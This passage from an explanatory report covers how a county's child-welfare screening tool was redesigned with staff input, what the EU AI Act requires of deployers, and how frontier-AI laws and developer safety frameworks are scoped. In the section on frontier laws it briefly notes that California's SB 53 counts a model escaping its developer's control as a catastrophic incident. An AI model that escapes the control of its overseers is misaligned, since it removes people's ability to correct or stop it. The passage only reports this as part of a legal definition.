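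Staff had got allegations included in the new version's score, but that version also gave them less freedom to depart from the score. It introduced the high-risk protocol, which made investigation the default for 24% of all reports. The county later added the low-risk protocol, which made closing the report the default for another 4%.

The county made these changes almost three years before Kawakami's team arrived, so they are not evidence that contextual inquiry influenced the model. But they did follow a study of how the tool had affected screeners' work. The county commissioned that study from a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, and published it in January 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The study may have helped to pass on the request. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*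 (2019) partly credits an independent evaluation of the tool's impact for the new version.

### Ten ideas for redesigning the tool

During their visits in 2021, the researchers also asked staff how the tool could be improved. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes ten ideas that they discussed with 12 call screeners and supervisors, mostly using sketches. They prepared three before the first visit and based the other seven on what they had seen and heard there. Not everyone saw every idea. The table gives the results for five of the ideas.

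| Idea | Staff who thought it would help at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Let staff add or remove information used in the score | 8 of 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Show which factors the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea was to let staff openly adjust the inputs to the score, which the county had feared they would do covertly. Staff had to include relatives who had died or no longer had any part in the child's life, and believed that these people distorted the score. One supervisor wanted to discount a father's jail term from ten years earlier. As a safeguard, some staff proposed showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores, with a written explanation of the difference. The developers would still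 need to test whether adjusted scores predicted anything.

Staff were less enthusiastic about a curve showing how uncertain the score was. Some said they would ignore it and just read the score at the peak. More of them liked the idea of a notice that a case was unusual or that information was missing. One screener remembered a child with serious mental health problems who got a low score, apparently because another county had provided the treatment and its records were not in the system. Staff had to investigate despite the score, and a notice about missing records would have explained why it was low.

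They disagreed about comparing families. Some thought similar cases would make decisions more consistent, while others feared they would entrench old biases. One supervisor rejected the whole principle: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." This is an objection to statistical prediction itself, so changing the screen would not resolve it.

These ratings show what staff wanted, which may differ from what would help them. The researchers did not build working versions or measure anyone's decisions. They note that in several experiments, explaining a model's output made people more likely to accept its mistakes. The county would therefore need to test the ideas on past cases, including some with wrong scores, before using them on families.

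Kawakami and colleagues did not report that the county had adopted any of the ten, and the county's current web page on the tool describes none of them. The nearest match is the county's 2024 plan to give screeners individual feedback on their overrides. There is no evidence that the plan came from the study, and it differs from the idea staff had discussed, which was feedback that only the worker would see. Two of the staff feared that managers would use even that to monitor them. The county could reduce that fear by keeping individual results from managers and out of appraisals.

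Allegheny County was unusually well placed to act on such ideas because it had commissioned its own model and could ask the developers to change its inputs. A council that rents a transcription tool can also ask its supplier for a change, but it may be one of many customers, and the supplier may depend on another company's model.

### What the law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives some deployers a legal reason to collect evidence from the workplace. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, selects job applicants or monitors employees. The Act calls the company responsible for developing such a system the provider.

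A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

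Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. For example, a public hospital would have to do this before using AI to rank emergency patients. The duty does not cover a drug checker that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

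The Act does not require anyone to observe the work, so a hospital could complete the assessment from documents alone. It might write that a nurse reviews every ranking, when in practice nurses do so only if the waiting room is quiet. A hospital that has watched its nurses sort patients without the software will know whether the promised review is realistic, and can use a pilot to see whether it happens.

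The Act also allows providers, under certain conditions, to test a high-risk system in real settings before putting it on the market. The provider normally needs an approved plan and the informed consent of the people taking part, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by another six. That is long enough for repeated visits like those Google's researchers made in Thailand, although the Act does not require providers to observe staff.

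After the system is on the market, the provider must keep collecting and analysing evidence of how it performs, including any that deployers supply. A field researcher's findings can reach the provider through this post-market monitoring. For example, a hospital could send the provider a count of alerts that arrived too late to be useful, and the provider would have to take that evidence into account. The hospital would remain responsible for its own shortage of nurses.

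As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for deployers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system, and allow several months for fieldwork if it wants the results to inform its assessment.

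### Laws and safety frameworks for frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) rather than the pharmacies and councils that use them.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. If pharmacists across the country missed dangerous prescriptions because of hourly targets, more than 50 people might die, but in separate incidents that the law was not written to address. The RAISE Act, which takes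 effect in January 2027, also mainly addresses severe harms from the models themselves.

Developers' own safety frameworks have had a similar focus. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers can reasonably test for these capabilities without visiting a workplace, but a developer could test its model against every threshold without learning how a hospital's staff respond to it.

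Developers have some evidence of that kind, including Google's study in Thai clinics and the first study of AI Consult in Kenya, which OpenAI funded. But the findings appeared in research papers about particular products, where someone deciding whether to release or buy a general-purpose model might not look for them.

Part of this evidence would fit naturally in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and limitations. The developer could include the paired prescriptions from the pharmacy study and report how often the model took account of the doctor's note. The developer should also say where the cases came from and which version of the software the pharmacists were using. Hospitals reading the result would know that the model had passed a test drawn from real work, and that they still had to check their own targets and staffing.
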